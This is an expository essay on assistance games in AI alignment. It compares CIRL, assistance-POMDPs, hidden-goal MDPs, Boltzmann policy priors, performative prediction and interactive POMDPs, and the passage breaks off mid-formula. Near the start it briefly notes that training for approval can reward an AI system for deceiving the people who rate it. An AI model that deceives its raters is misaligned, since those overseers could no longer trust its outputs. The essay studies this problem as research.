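# What is lost when an AI assistant models a person's policy as a fixed hidden variable

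## Assistance games and how the person becomes part of the hidden state

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person whose goal it cannot observe. The two players, a human and an assistant (often called a robot in the literature), share a reward that depends on a goal only the human knows. The assistant therefore has to infer the goal from the human's actions while it helps. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, study these games as an alternative to training a system to win approval. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that training for approval can reward a system for deceiving the people who rate its answers. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the human's actual goal instead of anyone's approval.

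Two-player games are hard to solve, so the usual approach is to convert the game into a problem for a single decision-maker. The two ways of doing this are easy to confuse because their hidden states look the same, but only one lets the human adapt to the assistant.

### A cook with a hidden recipe

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a cooking task. A human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), but she cannot tell the assistant which. At each step, the human and the assistant each prepare one unit of an ingredient or nothing. Both earn 1 if they make the dish she wants and 0 otherwise.

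A policy is a rule that says how likely an agent is to take each action in each situation. Suppose that the cook ignores the assistant and picks her first ingredient at random from those in her own recipe. If she wants soup, she takes bread, meat or tomatoes with probability 1/3 each. If she wants a sandwich, she takes bread or meat with probability 1/2 each. The assistant's belief is its probability distribution over what it cannot see, in this case the recipe, and it starts at even odds. When the cook takes bread, Bayes' rule weighs each recipe by how likely it made that move:

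$$P(\text{sandwich} \mid \text{bread}) = \frac{\frac12 \cdot \frac12}{\frac12 \cdot \frac12 + \frac12 \cdot \frac13} = \frac35$$

So bread is weak evidence. Tomatoes would be conclusive, since nobody puts them in this sandwich, but this kind of cook starts with them only one time in six.

Once the cook's policy is known, the assistant faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which a single agent cannot see the full state and acts on the probabilities of the possible states. A POMDP consists of states, actions, observations, the probabilities that link them, a reward, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In the kitchen, the state is the recipe plus the amounts already prepared, and the cook is part of the environment, like the stove. A solution is a conditional plan, such as preparing meat now, then bread if she prepares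 bread or tomatoes if she prepares tomatoes. The assistant's best response is the plan that earns the most reward given the cook's policy. The same plan might do badly with a cook who has other habits.

### The formal definition

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave the game its standard form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and many papers still use that title, or CIRL for short, as the name of the game. Inverse reinforcement learning is the practice of inferring what someone wants by watching them act. The cooperative version turns the watcher into a participant. The game is a tuple

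$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^A\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

with these parts:

- $S$, the states of the world, which both players see;
- $A^H$ and $A^A$, the actions open to the human and to the assistant;
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^A)$, the probability of each next state, given the present one and both actions;
- $\Theta$, the possible goals, one of which, $\theta$, is the human's own;
- $R(s, a^H, a^A; \theta)$, the shared reward, which depends on that goal;
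- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, the prior, a joint distribution over starting states and goals;
- $\gamma$, the discount factor.

Before play begins, a starting state and a goal $\theta$ are drawn from $P_0$. Both players know this prior, but only the human sees $\theta$, which never changes. At each step, both players observe the state, choose actions, see each other's action and receive the same reward. Then $T$ determines the next state. A decade later, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) still uses the same components, except that the human moves first within each step and the assistant responds.

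In the general case a policy may depend on everything a player has seen. For the human that includes $\theta$. The value of a pair of policies is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

$$J(\pi^H, \pi^A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^A_t; \theta)\right],$$

and since this is one number for both players, it makes sense to ask for the best pair. Nothing in the reward mentions teaching or learning. The human has a reason to teach all the same, because she earns more when the assistant understands her.

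Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are careful to distinguish finding the best pair of policies from solving the assistant's problem in practice. The best pair shows what the human and the assistant could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned her goal. People who use an assistant on the market have made no such arrangement with it.

### A coordinator who writes both policies

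The 2016 paper finds the best pair of policies by imagining a third party, the coordinator, an idea taken from Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis's work on decentralised control. The coordinator sees only what both players see, so it does not see $\theta$. At each step it gives the assistant an action and gives the human a decision rule, $\delta^H: \Theta \to A^H$, which lists one action for every possible goal. The human takes the action listed for her own goal. In the kitchen, the coordinator might tell her "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup" and tell the assistant "bread". Because the coordinator chose the rule, it knows which goals would lead to each of her actions and can update its belief over $\theta$ when she acts.

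The coordinator is a single agent with a partly hidden state, so its problem is a POMDP. By Theorem 1 of the paper, the hidden state space has size $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$, and for any pair of policies in the game the coordinator has a policy that achieves the same reward. In more general team problems, the hidden state would have to include each player's private history of observations, but the only private fact in an assistance game is the goal, which the human learns at the start.

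It follows (Corollary 1) that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief (and, for the human, on her goal). The belief matters because a human action both advances the task and changes what the assistant believes, and the value of that change depends on what the assistant already believes.

In Malik and colleagues' solution for the kitchen, the assistant starts by preparing meat. A human who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, while one who wants a sandwich prepares nothing. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here it shows the assistant that she wants a sandwich. The assistant can infer this only because she would have prepared tomatoes if she had wanted soup. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac make the general point that how the assistant's belief changes depends on the human's entire policy as well as on the action she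 took.

This approach takes a lot of computation because the coordinator must consider every possible decision rule at each step. Combined with the assistant's own actions, that gives $|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A^A|$ options. In a kitchen with three ingredients, each player has four moves, including doing nothing. With two recipes, the coordinator has 64 options per step, and with six it has 16,384.

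### A fixed person inside the environment

The other conversion drops the coordinator and no longer optimises the human's policy. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in the thesis *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the result an assistance-POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same term, and credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that solving an assistance-POMDP is equivalent to finding a best response to a fixed human policy.

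1. The designer settles on a human policy $\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$. It may come from recorded behaviour, from a theory of how people choose, or from a guess.
2. The state of the new problem is the pair $(s, \theta)$. The assistant sees $s$ and does not see $\theta$.
3. The human's move becomes part of the transition. When the assistant takes action $a^A$, the probability that the human does $a^H$ and the world moves to $s'$ is
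$$P(s', \theta', a^H \mid s, \theta, a^A) = T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^A) \cdot \mathbb{1}[\theta' = \theta] \cdot \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta).$$
The first factor is the physics of the kitchen. The middle one equals 1 if the goal has stayed the same and 0 otherwise. The last is the human.
4. The reward for an assistant action is the average of $R$ over the human's possible moves, weighted by $\pi^H$.
5. The human's action also serves as the assistant's observation. After seeing it, the assistant updates its belief by
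$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta) \cdot \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta).$$

$T$ drops out of the last formula because the physics is the same whatever the human wants. The assistant therefore learns about the goal only through the assumed policy, $\pi^H$. If $\pi^H$ is wrong, the assistant still applies Bayes' rule correctly, but to the wrong likelihoods.

The formula in step 3, which Malik and colleagues write in almost the same form, describes a table that a designer can fill in before running a solver. They explain that this fails if the human plans for changes in the assistant's belief, because what she does now then depends on what the assistant plans to do later. The solver is searching for that plan, so the table's entries change with every plan it tries, and the problem is no longer a POMDP. If the human only reacts to what the assistant has already done, the problem remains a POMDP, since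 the designer can store the relevant history in the state.

| | Coordinator's POMDP | Assistance POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | $(s, \theta)$ | $(s, \theta)$ |
| Source of the human's action | a decision rule that the solver picks | a policy that the designer supplies |
| Options per step with six recipes | 16,384 | 4 |
| What the solution is | a best pair of policies | a best response to one human policy |

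Even specialists conflate the two. Laidlaw and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the human policy depends only on the state and the goal, and they cite the 2016 paper for the existence of an optimal human policy of that kind. But the optimal human policy in that paper's Corollary 1 also depends on the assistant's belief, so the restriction is a modelling choice that the corollary does not justify.

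### Hidden-goal MDPs and the incentive to teach

The fixed person is older than CIRL. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, defined what they called a hidden-goal MDP (an MDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees the full state). Their examples of hidden goals include the dish someone means to cook and the folder someone is looking for on a computer. The definition is a tuple of nine items,

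$$\langle S, G, A, A', T, R, \pi, I_S, I_G \rangle,$$

and the seventh of them is the person's policy. It assigns probabilities to actions given the world state and the goal, and it "need not be optimal in any sense". The 2016 definition has no such entry. One way to picture a hidden-goal MDP is as a stack of ordinary decision problems, one per goal, with the assistant dropped into one of them at the start of each episode and not told which.

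Fern and colleagues explicitly assumed that the person has no memory, takes turns with the assistant, and acts in a world that the assistant sees in full. They regarded none of these assumptions as essential. The resulting assistants substantially reduced users' effort in two game-like environments with human subjects and in a test on folder navigation.

In their 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted that a hidden-goal MDP is a special case of their game, but objected that Fern and colleagues treat the human as part of the environment. They argued that treating her as an actor in her own right is crucial to modelling her incentive to teach. A designer can still write a teacher's habits into $\pi$, and the assistant will then learn from the lessons. But because $\pi$ is an input, the person in the model does not give more hints if the assistant gets better at reading them, or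 switch to spelling things out if it gets worse.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning has the same structure, with the human's policy fixed as that of an expert who acts as if no assistant were there. The 2016 paper uses a small example about paperclips and staples to show that this policy need not be the human's best response to the assistant it produces. In the kitchen example, Malik and colleagues compared the best cook-assistant pair with a pair in which the cook ignores the assistant and the assistant responds as well as it can. The best pair made the right dish every time, while the other pair failed in up to half the cases, depending on the number of recipes. Both players in the best pair are idealised, so the comparison measures the value of coordination in principle, not how much of it real people would supply.

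In a 2021 thesis, Hadfield-Menell described the fixed-policy model as useful but "wrong in potentially meaningful ways". He observed that the human's policy, $\pi^H$, strongly affects how much good the assistant can do, and that it can depend on the assistant's policy. The assistant's behaviour, or the design of the interaction, may therefore lead people towards more informative habits. A model that takes $\pi^H$ as an input cannot represent that possibility.

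### Why designers accept the simplification

The usual defence is computational. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013, originally 2000) studied teams whose members share a reward but see different things. They asked how hard it is to decide whether any joint policy earns at least a given amount within a limited number of steps. A computer can answer this in polynomial time for a single agent who sees everything. For a single agent in a POMDP, the question is PSPACE-complete, among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. With two or more agents, it becomes NEXP-complete. NEXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm and probably take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

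This result explains why people look for a one-player version, but it does not by itself justify treating the human as fixed, because the coordinator already brings assistance games below the NEXP bound while leaving the human free to adapt. Fixing the human also does not make the worst case easy. Fern and colleagues proved that hidden-goal MDPs are PSPACE-complete even when the world is deterministic, whereas ordinary POMDPs with deterministic dynamics are only NP-complete. In their proof, the goals are the clauses of a logical formula, and the person sets some of its variables at random while the assistant sets the others. The person's choices supply the randomness that the world lacks, and they don't reveal the goal until it is too late for the assistant to use it. Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological. In contrast, someone opening folders on a desktop usually reveals a good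 deal about her goal.

A fixed policy does keep the list of options short at each step and put the problem in standard form, so any existing POMDP method applies. That advantage has narrowed somewhat. Malik and colleagues found a way to work out the human's reply to the assistant's plan during planning, so the solver only has to choose among the assistant's actions. Their method requires the human's choices to depend on how much each action is worth to her, given that plan, but she may choose imperfectly. With two ingredients and three recipes, exact planning took 394.5 seconds by the coordinator's method and 0.11 seconds by theirs. At four recipes the older method ran out of memory, while the new one handled six in about 0.3 seconds.

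Those kitchens are tiny, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still regard planning over beliefs as too slow for an assistant to do while it is helping someone, except in special classes of game such as the one they identify. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a repeated game in which the human may have a new goal in each round and both sides learn as they go. It gives efficient algorithms that, in the long run, guarantee close to $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of what the best pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, an equality between two classes of problems that most theorists believe to be false.

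A better defence of the fixed policy than running time is that a designer controls only the assistant. The coordinator's solution also prescribes the human's actions, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players is "clearly infeasible in reality". But a designer can record and imitate people's behaviour, then use the imitation directly in step 1 of the construction. Laidlaw and colleagues used this approach to build an assistant for building houses in the video game Minecraft, where the number of possible goals exceeds $10^{400}$.

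Designers seldom know which policy to plug in, since an assistant will serve many different people. Fern and colleagues therefore start from a prior over policies, with more weight on those that are close to rational, and let the assistant revise it as it watches. In POMDP terms, the policy joins the goal in the hidden state, which becomes $(s, \theta, \pi^H)$, and the assistant updates its belief about both at once:

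$$b'(\theta, \pi^H) \propto b(\theta, \pi^H) \cdot \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta).$$

An assistant built this way can learn that its user is careless, skilled, or prone to dropping hints, but it treats each of these as a fact about her that was settled before their first interaction.

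## What drawing the human's policy once assumes

When the person's policy is part of the hidden state, the interaction runs as follows:

1. Before the first step, a single draw settles the person's goal and policy as a pair, $(\theta, \pi^H)$, from a prior $P(\theta, \pi^H)$. The prior covers pairs because goals and habits can go together. A cook who wants a difficult dish may also be one who wastes few moves.
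2. At each step, the person takes action $a^H$ with probability $\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$.
3. The assistant updates its belief after each action, which over $t$ steps gives
$$b_t(\theta, \pi^H) \propto P(\theta, \pi^H) \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi^H(a^H_i \mid s_i, \theta).$$
4. The assistant predicts her next action by averaging over goals and policies with these weights, and it plans on that basis.

### The Boltzmann policy distribution

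*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) derives a prior over policies from the task itself. It starts from Boltzmann rationality, a standard model of people who make mistakes, in which the probability of a course of action grows exponentially with its reward. In that model, mistakes are independent of each other. Suppose a commuter can walk to work by three routes, of which B is the shortest, and she takes route A four days running. Boltzmann rationality still predicts B for the fifth day, because in the model her action depends only on where she is and what she wants, and neither has changed.

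Laidlaw and Dragan applied the same exponential rule to whole policies:

$$P(\pi^H) \propto \exp\{\beta J(\pi^H)\},$$

where $J$ is the expected reward of the policy and $\beta$ sets how strongly people favour good policies over bad ones. Each morning on route A now adds weight to the policies that take route A, so the model predicts A for the fifth day. They take the reward as known, which leaves only the policy to infer, though they point out that one could run the model in reverse to infer rewards.

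There are far too many policies to list, so they trained a neural network that takes the current state and a vector of random numbers (1,000 of them in the main experiments) and outputs action probabilities. Each vector gives a different policy. Training rewarded the network for producing policies that were varied and did well at the task. They then sampled 50,000 policies, ran each one in the game, and trained a second network on the recordings to predict a player's next action from everything the player had done so far. None of this required human data.

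The test used recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup, in three kitchens. Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' actions no better than chance. The new model predicted them almost as well as behaviour cloning, which trained a network to imitate players in other recordings from the same kitchens. The new model did this within games of about three minutes. Players stand still for most of the recordings, which explains some of the gap between Boltzmann rationality and the other two. With those moments removed, Boltzmann rationality does better but still trails both, and the new model is slightly less accurate than behaviour cloning.

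Laidlaw and Dragan also trained assistants against each of these models and paired them with a stand-in for a human player. Assistants trained on the policy distribution did consistently better than those trained on Boltzmann rationality. Surprisingly, letting the assistant remember the player's earlier actions made little difference. They suggest this may be because such assistants are hard to train. Earlier work had found that scores with the stand-in correlate well with scores with real people, but because the stand-in was a fixed, behaviour-cloned policy, it could not show a player adjusting to one assistant differently from another.

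De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, put both the goal and the habits in the hidden state. Their assistant gives advice such as "have you considered doing this?", and the person decides whether to take it. The assistant starts with one prior over her reward and another over her biases. In one simulated task, the person picks sights for a day trip from 100 options. Roughly half of the simulated people had an anchoring bias, which made them refuse to consider any sight more than 500 metres from the route they had already planned. After 11 interactions, an assistant that inferred whether the person had this bias did better than both one that assumed everybody had it and one that assumed nobody did. In a second task, managing the stock of three products, people with this kind of assistant earned 185.5 on average, compared with 123.7 for people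 on their own and 187.6 for a program that knew the true reward and made every decision.

### Four assumptions

It is natural to describe all of this as assuming that "the person's policy is fixed", but that phrase covers four assumptions, which can fail separately:

1. The prior does not depend on the assistant's policy. Formally, $P(\theta, \pi^H \mid \pi^A) = P(\theta, \pi^H)$ for every assistant policy $\pi^A$ that the designer might deploy.
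2. The policy does not change during the interaction.
3. The person does not act to avoid being read.
4. The true policy is in the prior's support, meaning that the prior gives it some probability.

A user who has heard that a new assistant takes everything literally, and so spells things out from the first day, violates only the first assumption. Her policy never changes, but she would have had a different one with a different assistant. Someone who gets careless when she is tired violates the second, even if she would have tired as quickly with any assistant. Someone buying a present on a shared account may browse misleadingly to protect the surprise, which violates the third. The fourth fails whenever the designer has left out the rule the person follows.

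Independence from the assistant is the easiest of the four assumptions to overlook, because the notation omits the other player. Laidlaw and Dragan's prior uses the expected reward $J(\pi^H)$, which in a two-player game also depends on who the other player is. To handle this, they gave both players the same random vector, so the prior favours policies that work well with a partner of the same kind. In deployment, the partner is an assistant trained afterwards, but the prior's weights on policies don't change. A policy of waiting for someone else to fetch the onions does badly when both cooks follow it but very well when the assistant always fetches them.

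*Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) studies a player who faces an opponent of unknown type, and converts the problem into a POMDP whose hidden state contains the opponent's strategy. The transition rule gives probability 0 to any next state with a different strategy, so the strategy never changes in this model. Old evidence therefore counts as much as new evidence, which is a mistake if people change over time.

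The update rule allows for a secretive person. A designer could give some probability to policies that look the same whatever the goal is, and the assistant would then rightly learn little about the goal from a person who follows one of them. But designers usually build priors based on how well a policy does at the task, and hiding the goal doesn't help with that. Whether hiding is worth the effort depends on what the assistant does with what it learns, so a realistic prior over secretive policies would also have to depend on the assistant.

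The support condition is related to what game theorists call a grain of truth. The condition can fail through approximation even when the formal prior is broad. Laidlaw and Dragan's formal prior covers every policy that depends only on the current state, but their network covers fewer. When they tried a vector of 100 numbers instead of 1,000, they found it too inflexible to capture how people played. De Peuter and Kaski drew their simulated people from the same family of biased agents that the assistant modeled, so the condition held for the biases by construction. They acknowledge not testing what happens when the model of the person is wrong.

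### What a single draw can still represent

A person whose policy is drawn once can still react to the assistant. This follows from a theorem that Harold Kuhn proved in 1953. A player with a mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random before the game and sticks to it, while a player with a behavioural strategy randomises afresh at each decision. A player has perfect recall if she never forgets what she has seen or done. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) states that if a player has perfect recall, then for every mixed strategy there is a behavioural strategy that leads to each outcome with the same probability, whatever the other players do.

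Suppose that half of all cooks always start dinner with bread and the other half always start with meat. Now take a single cook who tosses a coin on the first evening and afterwards repeats whatever she did the night before. Every sequence of evenings is equally likely in both cases, so no assistant could tell whether it had met a random member of the population or the cook with the coin. For the general case, the construction is the averaging from step 4 above. If $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, the equivalent policy with memory is

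$$\bar\pi(a^H \mid h_t, \theta) = \sum_{\pi^H} b_t(\pi^H \mid h_t, \theta)\, \pi^H(a^H \mid s_t, \theta).$$

Conversely, if a person has perfect recall, deciding as she goes along is equivalent to drawing a complete plan at random before she starts. The plan can contain instructions such as "start with bread, but if the assistant fetches the wrong thing, hand it the tomatoes". A variable drawn before the interaction can therefore represent someone who corrects the assistant, punishes it or learns to trust it, as long as she is responding to what it has done.

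The equivalence between drawing a policy once and randomizing at each choice requires perfect recall. *Game Theory* illustrates this with a single player who makes two choices and has forgotten the first when she makes the second. She can pick a plan at random in advance so that her choices always match, half the time one way and half the time the other, but she cannot achieve this by tossing a coin at each choice. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) proves that perfect recall is necessary in a much broader class of games. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) extends the equivalence to players who do not know about some of the moves in the game, as is common among users of software.

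To benefit from Kuhn's theorem, a designer has to include policies that take the history as an input, and many human models leave them out. A draw over policies that depend only on the current state can represent habits, like the commuter's, but it cannot represent a person who changes her approach because the assistant has just misunderstood her, unless the state happens to record the misunderstanding. De Peuter and Kaski include one reaction, to the advice the person has just received. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues assume a human policy that takes neither the history nor the assistant's belief, which summarises it, as an input. A person building a house could use that belief to stop demonstrating the height of the walls once the assistant has understood it, but under the assumed policy she acts the same way whether or not it has.

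Drawing the policy once can also increase the memory needed to respond as well as possible. Zhu and Lin define a $K$-memory strategy as one that depends on the current state and the last $K$ steps. A player facing a single $K$-memory strategy needs at most $K$ steps of memory to respond as well as possible. If the strategy is drawn at random from several, any fixed amount of memory may be too little, and finding the best response is as hard as solving a class of POMDPs over an unlimited horizon. Solving POMDPs in general over such a horizon is undecidable, so no algorithm can do it in every case.

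They also show that a mixture may have no equivalent single strategy with the same length of memory. Averaging the strategies' action probabilities in each situation, the obvious candidate, can change what the other player earns, both in games with several states and in games where the strategies use memory. Zhu and Lin state that averaging is harmless in repeated games with one state and no memory, but their proof considers only an opponent who ignores the past. Suppose that an assistant earns a point each evening for guessing the cook's first ingredient. If the cook always starts with bread or always starts with meat, the assistant can learn which on the first evening and be right every evening after that, whereas it would be right only half the time with the averaged cook, who tosses a coin every evening. Cloning one memoryless policy from the pooled recordings of many users has the same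 effect, because it turns differences between people into randomness in one person's behavior.

Even with unlimited memory, a policy drawn once cannot represent a person who chooses her actions based on how the assistant will interpret them. In the paperclip-and-staple example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human first makes two items, and the assistant then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose that a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she ignored the assistant, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But an assistant that assumes she is ignoring it would take two staples as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She should therefore make one of each, which loses her 0.02 at first but gains her 4.1 when the assistant responds.

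If the designer replaces this assistant with one that pays no attention to what she makes, she should go back to making two staples. She moves first with either assistant, so it has not yet done anything she could react to. A policy with memory, or any draw over such policies, gives one set of probabilities for that opening move, so neither can describe what she does with both assistants. Her move changes because she expects something different from each assistant, and she could have learned what to expect from a manual, a friend or years with an earlier version. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from the behaviour the system assumes.

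### When a dismissal changes its meaning

The same problem can arise with data from real users, even a great deal of it. Take a music service whose listeners can dismiss a song. Its logs come from a period when a dismissal only skipped the song and had no effect on what came next. Listeners dismissed 90% of the songs they disliked and 20% of those they liked, and they disliked half of the songs overall. A dismissal then means dislike with probability

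$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.82.$$

The service then deploys an assistant that uses dismissals to decide what to play. Listeners notice, and some begin to dismiss songs they like because they do not want an hour of similar ones. If listeners now dismiss 60% of the songs they like and still dismiss 90% of those they dislike, the true probability that a dismissal means dislike is $0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60$, but the assistant still uses 0.82.

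The error is large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose dropping similar songs gains 1 if the listener dislikes them and loses 2 if she likes them. Dropping them is then worthwhile only if the probability that she dislikes them is above 2/3. The assistant expects to gain 0.45 per dismissal but loses 0.20 on average. More evidence raises the assistant's confidence but doesn't correct the error. After two dismissals of similar songs, if each is independent given the listener's taste, the assistant puts the probability of dislike at 0.95, when it is really 0.69.

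The assistant may not be able to detect the error from the data, either. The share of songs that listeners dismiss rises from 55% to 75%. If the assistant estimates how many songs people dislike while holding the dismissal rates at their logged values, it can fully explain the rise by concluding that people now dislike 79% of what they hear, when the true share is still half.

A broader prior would help somewhat. If it included listeners who dismiss 60% of the songs they like, the assistant could at least consider the correct explanation. But a dismissal rate of 75% fits both explanations equally well, so the assistant would need other evidence, such as what people say when asked about a song. De Peuter and Kaski cite a related 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, which shows that an observer cannot always work out both a person's biases and her reward from her behaviour.

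The 60% figure also applies to one particular assistant. Listeners might be much more careful with the button if a single dismissal removed a whole genre. A designer choosing between several assistants needs an estimate for each, and the logs don't contain data on any of them.

### Stable and optimal deployments

Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. In 1976, Robert Lucas objected to predicting the effects of new economic policies with statistical models of how people had behaved under past ones. People choose their behaviour partly in response to policy, so the estimated relationships could change as soon as the government acted on them. The classic example is the Phillips curve, a historical relationship in which inflation was higher when unemployment was lower. The relationship depended on what people expected inflation to be, and a government that tried to lower unemployment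 by accepting higher inflation would change those expectations.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem a general mathematical form for machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict, as when a bank expects a customer to default, charges her more interest, and thereby makes default more likely. Let $\phi$ stand for the parameters of the deployed model, $D(\phi)$ for the distribution of data that arises when that model is in use, and $\ell(z; \phi)$ for its loss on a data point $z$. There are two natural candidates for a good model:

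$$\phi_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\phi_{\text{stable}})}\, \ell(z; \phi), \qquad \phi_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\phi)}\, \ell(z; \phi).$$

A stable model has the lowest loss on the data it produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest loss when the designer judges each candidate on the data that candidate would produce. If the data distribution does not depend on the model, the stable and optimal models are the same.

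The music service shows that the best deployment need not be stable. While dismissals have no effect, the data give 0.82, which is above 2/3, so retraining turns the steering on. The data then give 0.60, and retraining turns it off again. Listeners go back to their old habits and the cycle repeats, so neither deployment is stable. If these are the only two options, leaving the steering off is better, because it loses nothing, whereas steering loses 0.20 per dismissal. Yet retraining always turns it back on. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example of the same pattern, in which the retrained parameter alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

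They also prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data shift only slightly when the model changes slightly, and if the loss is smooth and curved enough relative to that shift. The music service doesn't meet the first condition, because a tiny change in an estimate near 2/3 switches the steering fully on or off.

Even when retraining converges, the result may not be optimal. In another of their examples, the model predicts a biased coin whose bias grows with the prediction. If $\mu$ is the coin's own bias and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the feedback, the stable parameter is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With both $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ set to 0.2, training on data from before deployment gives 0.20, the stable value is 0.25, and the optimal value is 0.33. Their expected squared errors in deployment are 0.194, 0.188 and 0.183,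 respectively. Only the stable model describes the deployed coin correctly. The optimal model overstates the bias, but this makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

The gap in this example is small, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that it stays small when the feedback is weak and some fairly strong conditions hold. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that it can also be arbitrarily large, and that methods for finding stable models sometimes converge to the one with the highest loss in deployment. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, explains why the optimal model is harder to find. A designer can check that a model is stable using only that model and the data it produces, but to check that it is optimal, she has to know how every alternative would do on the data that the alternative would produce. Some methods therefore require a mathematical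 model of how people respond to deployment.

Performative prediction drops only the first of the four assumptions. It lets the data depend on which model is in use, but Perdomo and colleagues require that dependence to stay the same over time, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same data distribution. Their framework therefore doesn't cover listeners who take months to work out what the dismiss button does.

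## Interactive POMDPs: putting the other agent's beliefs into the state

A listener who is still learning what a dismiss button does has beliefs about the assistant, and she will use the button differently as those beliefs change. An interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) can represent this. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011, originally 2005) adds models of the other agent to the hidden state of a POMDP, and some of those models have beliefs of their own. An agent can then reason about what the other agent knows, what it is about to learn and, at greater depth, what it thinks the first agent knows.

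Interactive POMDPs (I-POMDPs) were designed for self-interested agents, possibly with conflicting goals, so the framework does not require a shared reward. It also does not rely on equilibrium, the usual solution concept in game theory. A game may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and an equilibrium does not specify what a player should do against someone who is not following it. In an I-POMDP, each agent predicts what the other will do and chooses its best response to that prediction. This suits an AI assistant because its user has not agreed to play any particular equilibrium.

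### The interactive state

Let $i$ be the agent that is planning and $j$ the other one. An I-POMDP for $i$ is a tuple

$$\langle IS_i, A, T_i, \Omega_i, O_i, R_i \rangle, \qquad IS_i = S \times M_j,$$

where $S$ is the set of physical states and $M_j$ the set of possible models of $j$. A pair of the two is an interactive state. $A$ contains the joint actions of both agents, $T_i$ gives the probability of each next physical state, $\Omega_i$ lists what $i$ can observe, $O_i$ gives the probability of each observation, and $R_i$ is the reward for $i$.

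A model of $j$ can be any computable rule that turns what $j$ has observed so far into probabilities for its next action. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi divide these rules into two classes. Subintentional models attribute no beliefs or goals to $j$. The simplest assumes that every action is equally likely. Another, fictitious play, assumes that $j$ picks actions from a fixed but unknown distribution, which $i$ estimates from the actions it has seen $j$ take. A policy cloned from recordings is also subintentional, because it is only a table of probabilities.

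Intentional models treat $j$ as a rational agent with a decision problem of its own. Such a model, which game theorists call a type, has two parts:

$$m_j = (b_j, \hat m_j).$$

The belief $b_j$ is what $j$ currently thinks about the world and perhaps about $i$. The frame $\hat m_j$ is everything else that determines what $j$ would do: its available actions, its senses, its understanding of how the world works, its rewards, and how it weighs later rewards against earlier ones. To predict a type's next action, $i$ solves that type's decision problem. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that $j$ always takes an optimal action, choosing at random among ties, but a designer modelling real people would want to allow for mistakes.

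### Updating a belief about a belief

In an ordinary POMDP, the agent revises its belief about the state after each action and observation. In an I-POMDP, it must also work out how the other agent has revised its own. Suppose that $i$ has just taken action $a_i$ and observed $o_i$. Its update has four steps:

1. For each type that $j$ might have, $i$ predicts $j$'s action, $a_j$.
2. It works out where the two actions would have taken the physical state, and what $j$ would probably have observed there.
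3. It updates $j$'s belief for each of those possible observations, as $j$ would.
4. It weighs every resulting combination of physical state and type by how well it explains $o_i$.

The first three steps give a prediction for each possible action of $j$:

$$\hat b_i(s', b_j', \hat m_j \mid a_j) = \sum_{s,\, b_j} b_i(s, b_j, \hat m_j)\, P(a_j \mid b_j, \hat m_j)\, T_i(s' \mid s, a_i, a_j) \sum_{o_j} O_j(o_j \mid s', a_i, a_j)\, \mathbb{1}[b_j' = U_j(b_j, a_j, o_j)].$$

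Here $U_j$ is $j$'s own belief update, and the indicator at the end keeps only the new belief to which it leads. The fourth step is a correction:

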